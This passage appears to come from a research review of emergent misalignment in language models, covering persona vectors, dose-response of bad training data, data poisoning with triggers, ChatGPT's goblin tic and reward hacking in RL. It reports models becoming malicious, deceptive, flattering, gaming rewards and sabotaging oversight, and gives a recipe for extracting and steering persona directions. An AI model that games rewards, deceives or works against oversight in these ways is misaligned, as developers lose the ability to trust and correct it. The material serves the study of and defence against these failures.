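Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature analysis on their four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The feature was active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. As a control in the other three models, they steered with random features from among those that fine-tuning had changed most. At their best setting, these random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning.

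Even so, only about a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment. The increase in a feature's activity during fine-tuning did not predict how well steering with it worked. A feature can therefore become more active during fine-tuning without causing the misbehaviour.

The features also count against a simpler explanation, that bad examples only weaken a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had begun to give harmful answers to innocent requests, and found no strong change in its results on a test of harmful requests. Loss of refusals and emergent misalignment can evidently occur separately.

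### How to extract a persona vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and others proposed a simpler way to find a persona's direction without an autoencoder. It works for any trait someone can describe in words.

1. Write pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite. Chen and others used five pairs per trait, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes.
2. Have the model answer a set of questions under each prompt.
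3. Use an LLM judge to score the answers from 0 to 100, and keep those that clearly follow their prompt.
4. Average the model's internal activity over the words of each answer, and subtract the average for one group from the average for the other.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) writes the last step, for a trait t and a layer ℓ of the network, as

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

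where D⁺ and D⁻ are the answers with and without the trait and h(x) is the average activity for answer x. For an "evil" vector, one question might ask what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. The evil answers advise keeping the cash, the others advise returning it, and much of what is specific to wallets cancels out.

Researchers can add the vector to a model's activations to strengthen the trait, or measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model along the vector. According to Li and colleagues, Chen and others took this measurement, found that narrow fine-tuning caused broad persona shifts, and offered these shifts as an explanation for emergent misalignment.

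The persona account holds only if these directions exist before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that they form very early. In Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. Because base models do not reliably follow system prompts, the researchers described a character called Alex who meant to cause harm and had the model continue the story. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one), but they still steered the finished chat model.

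If steering a model along a direction makes it behave badly, we know that the direction can cause bad behaviour, but fine-tuning might have produced that behaviour in another way.

### Removing the direction during training

Nadaf tested that by blocking the route. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were the same, the difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. In each of four unrelated fields, including computer code, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The directions from different fields overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

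During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity at every step:

$$h \leftarrow h - U U^{\top} h$$

Here the columns of U are the directions, so the model can still use everything at right angles to them.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
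| The same number of random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added while answering (strongest usable dose) | 45.4% |

As the dose in the last row increased, the rate rose steadily from zero, passing through 5.6% and 19.8%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

This is the best causal evidence for the persona account, but removing the directions also stopped the fine-tuned model from giving bad advice in the field it was trained on. The model may never have learned to give that advice, in which case the experiment does not show that the narrow fault can be separated from the broad one. This result is consistent with the persona account, since being a reckless adviser may itself be part of the character. But removing the directions might instead have left the model unable to portray any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish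 between these explanations.

Removing the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so they may matter more for how the behaviour forms than for how the model later expresses it. The directions are "pre-existing" only in the sense that they were there before the harmful fine-tuning. They came from a finished chat model, so earlier post-training may have helped to form them. All the results are from that one model.

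### One evil character, or similarity to the data?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves most like its training data on questions similar to that data. They object to describing the result as an evil persona. To test their account, they took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored how evil the model's answers were.

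Prompts closer to the training data drew worse answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was came to −0.73. The starting models showed almost no correlation (−0.07). The correlation is partly a product of the method, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that gave the best result in each model. But it appeared in many layers, so a developer could predict roughly which prompts will make a model misbehave before training it.

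They then compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. Distance predicted evil in all four fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of −0.75. With the evil instruction, the correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on a general evil persona, although in Olmo the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.

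The form of the data mattered as well as its content. On average, the same bad content caused about half as much misalignment when written as a programming task as when written as advice. The directions extracted from different misaligned models were also not always similar. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Subtracting the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

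This is a serious problem for the idea that all bad examples strengthen one shared harmful persona. Much of the evidence for a common direction in open models comes from datasets of bad advice, which resemble each other in form. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o models trained on code as well as in those trained on advice, but the code models talked more about control and privacy violations, while the advice models more often gave users harmful recommendations. Adding the toxic persona feature led to illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, which came from a sarcasm feature. Domingues and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions could behave differently. Between two such models, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28 on their scale.

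Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Perhaps a model learns about a character from a story but takes on the character only when the text appears as the assistant's turns in a conversation. The language model's phrasing could also be responsible, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

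Examples that openly display a character can have a larger effect than mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and cars in the voice of an evil, a flattering or a fabricating character. Models trained on one subject showed the trait on the others. For instance, models trained on fabricated answers in one field also confidently made up information in other fields. Evil answers caused much more misalignment than incorrect advice. Incorrect advice caused almost none here, although the same kind of data had strong effects in GPT-4o. Because the examples contained the trait itself, the result shows that a character can spread between subjects but doesn't show that plain mistakes create one.

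The similarity and persona explanations are compatible if a model can link a character to a particular setting. Saxena's models, described earlier, gave many more misaligned answers when the prompt contained an instruction from their training data. A model may have learned that the assistant is malicious in certain kinds of conversation. The evidence supports a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens several features linked to bad characters, more in some settings than in others, but not the stronger version, in which one evil character replaces the assistant everywhere.

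### Misalignment from harmless tastes

Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that some reported misalignment has little to do with bad examples. Their Llama-3.1-8B model with unpopular tastes, described earlier, gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time. Another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on harmless answers about excrement, did so 4.52% of the time. They suggest that unusual data may weaken a model's earlier training. On this view, a 5% rate after training on bad advice would not be evidence of a malicious persona.

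The objection is strongest against small effects, such as the 1.8% to 8.0% that Nadaf measured after training on code. It can't account for rates of 20% or 30%, especially when good answers to the same kinds of question give rates near zero. The effect of the two harmless datasets may also be emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on unpopular tastes and found that its misalignment direction closely matched the one from bad medical advice (cosine similarity 0.80). A model might associate someone who loves out-of-tune recorder solos with contrariness in general. That would be a persona effect without any harmful data, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

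### How stable is the change?

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the misalignment.

Rao and colleagues tested whether a model that has recovered from misalignment can become misaligned again. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase, recovered within 40 safe examples in the second, and stayed aligned in the third. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the risky advice misaligned the model again.

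Answer length therefore explained the apparent immunity, but not the original misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. In studies of recovery, a difference in style between good and bad examples can be mistaken for a lasting change in values.

They also looked for a phase transition, a sudden change inside the model at the moment when it becomes misaligned. Edward Turner and others had reported one in 2025. Let v_t be the trained parameters after step t. The test compares the path just before and just after that step:

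$$\cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

The measure is −1 if training moves in a straight line and +1 if it turns back on itself. Rao and colleagues saw it spike around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment and did not clearly recur when misalignment returned in later phases. Nadaf objects that they had no baseline for how much the measure varies by chance, but the mismatch in timing still makes it of little use as a warning.

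Misbehaviour tends to appear late in training, whether or not it appears suddenly. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-code task before the misalignment became detectable. This fits with Nadaf's finding that training pushes the model slightly towards harmful answers from the first step, since a small push can take many steps to show in what a model writes.

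A finished model's behaviour can also vary with small changes to the prompt. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, which left the meaning largely unchanged. Across 200 such versions of a question, average evil scores had a spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. If these models have a persona, it is much less consistent than a person's character, which would not change because of a stray word at the end of a question.

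## How much bad data does it take?

The most direct test of amplification compares the share of bad examples in a training set with the share of bad answers the model gives afterwards. In most mixtures researchers have tried, the share of bad answers was lower than the share of bad examples, and it was often zero when half or fewer of the examples were bad. The main exceptions involve prompts that resemble the bad examples. However, a model can change internally before its answers change, and adding clean data can make bad examples more harmful.

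### Bad answers on the subject of the training data

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. In each set, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples were correct. They then tested each model on about 100 new questions on the same subject, and an LLM judge graded the answers. The table shows how many answers the judge graded poor or dangerous when the incorrect training examples were obviously wrong.

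| Share of bad examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The original GPT-4o gave four bad answers about code and none on the other subjects. Only the law model trained on 90% bad examples gave bad answers at the same rate as they appeared in its training data, and every other model's rate was lower than its data's.

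The low counts in the upper rows are partly due to the temperature of zero, which tends to hide a fault in the minority and exaggerate one in the majority. At 75% bad data, a model that imitated its data perfectly would have given bad answers nearly every time, but these models did so 29% to 58% of the time. The experiment therefore found no amplification even where the test favoured finding it.

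Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that 10% to 25% bad data dramatically degrades performance, but in their results section they call the effect insignificant. The counts above support the results section. The number of finance answers graded excellent did fall from 89 to 16 after training with 10% bad data. But this drop may come from the style of the correct examples, because the researchers trained no model on correct data alone. The point marked "100% correct" in their graphs is the original GPT-4o.

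### Misbehaviour on other subjects

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models questions unrelated to their training, and a judge rated how evil the answers were. With 90% subtly wrong examples, 46.5% of the law model's answers and 38.9% of the finance model's were evil. With 75% bad examples, the rate was at most 9.5%, and with 50% or fewer it was zero. The code models gave no evil answers at any share. (The published health figures duplicate the finance ones, so they are probably an error.)

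Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, also on GPT-4o and with 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75%.

The threshold can disappear when the test resembles the bad data. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, instructing the model to write its answer as a Python string made misalignment common even when only a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat.

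Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested much smaller shares of bad data by adding wrong medical advice to general instruction data. One test measures honesty under pressure by checking whether a model's answer contradicts the one it gives when asked plainly. Adding 1% bad data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25% relative to the original model, but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 8%. Another test measures how often a model gives a deceptive final answer even though its reasoning shows that it knows better.

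| Study | Model and bad data | Test | Bad share | Misbehaviour | Above the bad share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, subtly wrong legal answers | Unrelated questions | 90% | 46.5% | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, wrong legal or financial answers | Unrelated questions | 50% | 0% | No |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, subtly wrong health advice | Unrelated questions | 25% | Mild | No |
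| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o, insecure code | Unrelated questions | 90% | Under 0.4% | No |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o, insecure code | The same, with a coding cue | 20% | 22.3% | Yes |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4.1, insecure code | The same, with a coding cue | 20% | 31.2% | Yes |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4.1, insecure code | The same, with a coding cue | 90% | 43.3% | No |
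| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong medical advice | Deception | 2% | 22.8% | Yes, but 18.9% with no bad data |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong medical advice | Deception | 20% | 23.5% | Yes, but 25.7% with no bad data |

The two clearest excesses occurred with a coding cue and 20% insecure code. But insecure code made up 100% of the training examples that looked like coding tasks, even though it was only 20% of the whole training set. If the cue leads a model to treat a question as a coding task, the relevant share is closer to 100%, and 22% is well below that.

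The deception rates exceed the share of bad data mainly because they were already high without it. Qwen's percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the difference between 18.9% and 22.8% is only seven answers, which could easily be chance. But Qwen's rate kept rising with the share of bad data, reaching 26.3% with 20% bad data. Llama's rate followed no steady pattern. It was 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

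### Changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues tracked GPT-4o's toxic-persona feature in models fine-tuned on the same mixtures. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although those models still scored zero for misalignment.

A steady internal change could produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives a malicious answer to 1 in 100,000 ordinary questions, and training it only on bad data raises that rate to 20%. Suppose also that the log-odds of a malicious answer rise in proportion to the share of bad data in the training set.

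| Share of bad data | Rate of malicious answers | Expected number in 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.002% | 0.007 |
| 25% | 0.013% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.16% | 0.6 |
| 75% | 1.9% | 8 |
| 100% | 20% | 80 |

A researcher who read 400 answers from each model would probably see no effect at 25% bad data and would report a threshold somewhere above 50%, though the underlying change had no threshold.

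The same arithmetic may explain why Hu and colleagues saw effects at such small shares, since a small dose of bad data can be easier to detect when the fault being tested is already common. An increase of 0.3 in log-odds raises a deception rate from 19% to 24%, but it raises a rate of 1 in 100,000 to only 1.3 in 100,000. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty with 1% to 5% bad data, and only marginal improvement when the share is reduced from 50%.

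Developers still can't use the feature's activity to predict how often a model will misbehave, because Vetter and colleagues found that the feature can become more active without causing any misbehaviour.

### One subject or several?

Nadaf tested whether a fixed quantity of bad data does more harm when it covers several subjects. Each training set for Qwen2.5-14B had about 230,000 tokens, and the most varied one was divided among four subjects. For comparison, Nadaf trained a separate model on each subject's portion and added up their parameter changes. The resulting merged model was based on the same examples, but no training run had mixed subjects.

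The main measure was how much training raised the log-probability of preset harmful answers to unrelated questions. The increase was 128.2 for the model trained on all four subjects together and 115.6 for the merged model. Training on a mixture of harmless data from four subjects produced an increase of 115.2, so bad content did not cause most of the increase. The model trained on all four subjects exceeded this harmless baseline by about 13, a statistically reliable difference but much smaller than the 44 that Nadaf had set in advance as a meaningful effect.

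The result also depended on the measure. Training made preset good answers more likely too. When Nadaf subtracted that increase, the jointly trained model scored 9.2 below the merged one, but still 6.3 above the model trained on harmless data.

Of the models' own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on bad data from four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). After training on only two subjects, code and finance, 41.0% were misaligned. Spreading bad data across subjects may therefore make it somewhat more harmful, but the number of subjects is a poor predictor of misalignment.

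### When clean data makes bad data stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean examples strengthened the effect of bad ones, though developers would expect them to dilute it. The bad examples were answers that gamed a stated grading rule, each paired with a system prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such inoculation prompts to tie a fault to an explicit request, so that the model doesn't show the fault when nobody requests it.

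The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary prompt calling it a helpful assistant. Every training set had 970 examples. After training on bad examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was higher, at 15.7%, when only 194 of the examples (20%) were bad and the rest were clean. Under the ordinary prompt, 4.5% of answers from the model trained on this mixture were misaligned, about the same as before training.

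The 15.7% figure is below the 20% share of bad examples, so training amplified misalignment relative to the starting model but not relative to the data. Clarke and colleagues also report each run at the checkpoint where misalignment under the inoculation prompt was highest, which somewhat raises the figures for all the trained models.

The effect was larger in their other experiments. After training on 600 old-fashioned bird names, each requested by a user called Michael, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names raised that to 71.9%, while the persona stayed rare in answers to other users. The judge in this experiment was lenient. A small image classifier showed the same pattern, so the effect is not limited to language models.

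### Why a contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Every bad example contains both a task, such as naming a bird, and a trigger, such as the name Michael. The model can't tell from these examples which of the two goes with the trait. Let u be the part of the trait it attributes to the task and v the part it attributes to the trigger. With n_p bad and n_c clean examples, training minimises

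$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

The first term is the error on the bad examples, which have the full trait. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists a change in each attribution. a is much smaller than c because the task takes up far more of each example than a single name does, so a small parameter change is enough to link the trait to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they penalise u. q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the bad ones.

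Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p(1-u-v) = (a+q\,n_c)\,u = c\,v$$

and solving for v gives

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary chat message from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so v determines how much of the trait appears in the reply. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 bad examples alone gives v = 3%. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean examples raises v to 37%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%.

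The formula implies three conditions for the trait to appear, and the experiments largely support them. The bad examples need a trigger that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the users' names in nine versions of an experiment on number lists, the trait never appeared. There must also be enough bad examples, because c/n_p stays large when n_p is small, however much clean data there is. The clean examples must also resemble the bad ones. The table shows how replacing the clean examples changed the result for Qwen3-8B when 20% of the examples were bad.

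| Clean examples | Misaligned under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Mathematics word problems | 6.0% |
| None (bad examples only) | 6.7% |

The regression does not explain some results. Enough bad examples can teach a trait without any clean data, as about 50,000 number lists did in a Gemma model, but the formula gives a v near 3% however many there are. The choice of optimiser also affects the experimental results, and the formula does not account for it.

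Misbehaviour can become tied to a trigger even without clean data, as it did with the training instruction in Saxena's medical models. Adding good medical advice without the instruction left those models' misalignment rates about the same. Homeopathic learning is therefore a risk mainly when the bad examples have little effect on their own, and a developer who tested those examples separately would judge them harmless.

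### Which fault appears first?

In the workshop study *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct, mildly flawed or strongly flawed answers about medicine or mathematics. Every two training steps, a judge scored the model from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for malice.

With flawed medical data, the hallucination score began to rise at step 2 and peaked at about 95. The malice score began to rise at steps 14 to 16 and reached 31 to 47 by step 20. With flawed mathematics data, hallucination rose above 60, but malice stayed below 1. Both scores stayed near zero after training on correct answers.

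Park and colleagues say the gap between the onsets of the two faults in medicine is 18 to 22 checkpoints, or about 40 steps. But the onsets they report are only six or seven checkpoints apart, so the order of the faults is better supported than the length of the gap.

One proposed explanation is that hallucination appears before malice because post-training suppresses hallucination only lightly, while malice requires reversing stronger safety training. A simpler possibility is that the flawed examples are themselves false statements, so the model learns directly to state falsehoods, and any malice has to generalize from that.

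They propose using hallucination as an early warning and stopping training before malice appears, but they did not test this. The method would have given false alarms in the mathematics runs. The time available to stop training also varies with the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment usually fell between steps 8 and 24 of a 40-step run. In the medical runs, malice appeared within the first 3% to 4% of training.

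### What a percentage can predict

For a given model, subject and test, a larger share of bad data usually means more misbehaviour. A developer who halves the share can reasonably expect some improvement, except in cases like those Clarke and colleagues found, where misalignment was highest at intermediate shares.

The percentage of bad data alone does not predict how often a model will give misaligned answers. With 20% bad data, the share of misaligned answers ranged from almost none on ordinary questions to 31% on questions with a coding cue. To estimate where in that range a model will fall, a developer needs to know what distinguishes the bad examples from the rest and how often users' prompts will share that feature. Testing the bad examples separately is not enough, because their effect can depend on the clean data they are mixed with.

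The number of bad examples can matter more than their share of the data. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier study in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a triggered behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. In a corpus of 10 million documents, 250 is 0.0025%, while a 1% limit on bad data would allow 100,000 bad documents.

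## Can a reward spread a trait beyond the setting where it was given?

In RL, there is often no dataset in which a developer could measure the share of bad examples. The developer chooses what to reward and where, perhaps under one system prompt or on one kind of task. But the model uses the same parameters in every setting, so a habit rewarded in one may become more common in others. The best-documented case from a widely used product is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which is harmless.

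### Goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI did not find the increases alarming.

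Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities. One of these, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

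A prompt that asks for playful language could cause some of this without any training, so OpenAI also examined its rewards. For each task, its coding agent, Codex, compared answers that models had written during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

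OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

We would expect an equal proportional rise if training strengthened the habit without tying it to the prompt. For example, if creatures appear in 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.02% of other answers, and training adds 1.1 to the log-odds in both settings, the rates roughly triple, to 5.8% and 0.06%. If the model had learned the habit only as part of the Nerdy character, the rate in other answers would have stayed at 0.02%. A developer who looked only at percentage points would probably miss the spread, because the rate in other answers rises by just 0.04 points.

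OpenAI measured how concentrated the creature words were in Nerdy responses, how much the reward favored them, and how their use rose in parallel elsewhere. It infers that the Nerdy reward caused the rise elsewhere. The inference is reasonable and cautiously worded, but OpenAI does not report the most direct test, an otherwise identical training run without the Nerdy reward. The audit also can't show that the creature words themselves earned the higher scores, because answers that contained them may have been more playful in other ways, though the habit would have grown in either case. OpenAI argues that the model had not just picked up an internet fashion, because a fashion should have spread more evenly across personalities.

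The habit could also have spread through the training data. Developers reuse answers from RL as examples for SFT, so the next model can learn a tic from rewarded answers. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

It is hard to tell how much each route contributed. If the parallel rise happened within one RL run, it suggests that shared parameters were responsible, because reused answers have no effect until a later stage trains on them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, possibly because of the reused answers. However, OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected that model directly.

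OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If its former users then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, retiring the personality would by itself have removed about two-thirds of all mentions. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it had to add an instruction to the prompt.

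### Rewarding wrong answers

Harmful traits can spread in a similar way. In their work on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues used RL to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and a "helpful-only" version of it that had received no safety training. The tasks were coding and advice about health, law and car maintenance. A language model graded the answers, rewarding accurate ones in some runs and inaccurate ones or insecure code in others.

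They then gave each model 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned behaviour, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power.

In many of the fields, models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned as training went on. Later checkpoints also wrote more incoherent text, so Wang and colleagues reported the latest checkpoint at which no more than about 5% of answers were incoherent. The runs they compare may therefore have had different amounts of training.

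This result rules out the explanation that emergent misalignment depends on traces of an instruction left in the training data. In the SFT experiments, another model wrote the bad answers after being told to be incorrect, and its wording might have carried traces of that instruction. A reward carries far less information than a written answer. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, while a 200-token answer can carry hundreds. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it. Their argument is a little weaker if the grader scored brazenly bad answers higher than subtly bad ones, because the reward would then have favoured a brazen manner as well as wrong answers.

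With RL, the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. In the SFT experiments on GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in RL because RL trains the model on its own answers.

For example, a model's wrong advice about brakes might come from carelessness or from an intent to make the driver crash. Suppose 20% of the helpful-only model's wrong answers are malicious, compared with 0.5% of the safety-trained model's. If careless and malicious answers earn the same reward, RL makes both more common, and malicious answers start with a share 40 times as large in the helpful-only model. In SFT, both models imitate the same answers, so the difference in their starting points should matter less.

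Safety training does not always help, however. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* reports experiments on 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained with RL in three environments. Safety training reduced or increased harmful behaviour depending on the design of the environment. Larger models were safer in some environments but exploited the task in more harmful ways in others. The finding about o3-mini may therefore not hold for other tasks.

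### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, is a more realistic danger than developers rewarding bad medical advice on purpose. For instance, a coding model might mark the difficult tests as ones to skip. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found that models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they found no broad misalignment.

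Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and others, studied models that had learned to reward-hack in the company's production environments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike the training data.

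Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute looked for the same effect in open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports misalignment in some tests but not consistently. The team used the prompt to tell some models about the available hacks, and taught others about them by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The prompted models gave the most egregious individual answers, but some of the models trained on documents were misaligned more often overall. One of the most misaligned was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

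A reader's comment on the post points out that misalignment was low on every test except one, called Frame Colleague, and that the error bars were fairly wide. The comment also mentions that misalignment was highest on average when the prompt asked the model to hack. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, as developers use such inoculation prompts to limit misalignment.

Golechha and colleagues also saw more misalignment in runs without a KL penalty, where the model reasoned about the hack in writing. They think a similar effect in production could help explain why a model's written reasoning sometimes doesn't reflect what it is doing. If so, a developer who reads a model's reasoning for signs of cheating could be misled when the model was trained with a KL penalty.

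Reward hacking may teach a model different things, which would help explain why the results differ. A model that learns to skip difficult tests may have learned only a trick for coding tasks, which has no use elsewhere. Or it may have learned that it is a dishonest assistant, in which case it should also be dishonest in other conversations. Nobody has yet shown which features of the training determine which of these a model learns. Developers can't assume that a cheating model will become malicious, or that it will cheat only on coding tasks.

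### Harmless opinions with harmful effects

The goblins stayed harmless as they spread, but training on harmless content can have worse effects, at least in supervised fine-tuning. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports on GPT-4.1 after it was trained to express a liking for unpopular music, architecture and atmospheres. An average of 15.9% of its answers to the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment were misaligned, though the training data contained no directly misaligned behaviour.

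This effect is larger than the 5.9% that Gupta and colleagues measured in a small Llama model with similar tastes. They suggested that unusual data of any kind might weaken a model's earlier training. The Center on Long-Term Risk varied the kind of preference in its experiments and traced the misalignment to how unpopular the preference was. That counts against Gupta and colleagues' suggestion, unless unpopular preferences are also more unusual to the model than popular ones.

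These models learned by imitating examples, so the result doesn't show that rewarding odd tastes would have the same effect. But it should worry developers who design rewards for personality. Rewarding contrarian opinions about music would seem as harmless as rewarding a nerdy manner, and checking the rewarded answers for harmful content would find nothing wrong.

### Flattery and human preferences

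Flattery shows how a reward can spread even before it reaches the language model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Flattery is an obvious risk in preference training because people choose between answers and often like to be told they are right.

The preference need not be strong. Suppose that, when two answers are equally useful, judges pick the more flattering one 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices gives flattery a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the KL penalty has a β of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of flattery by

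$$e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

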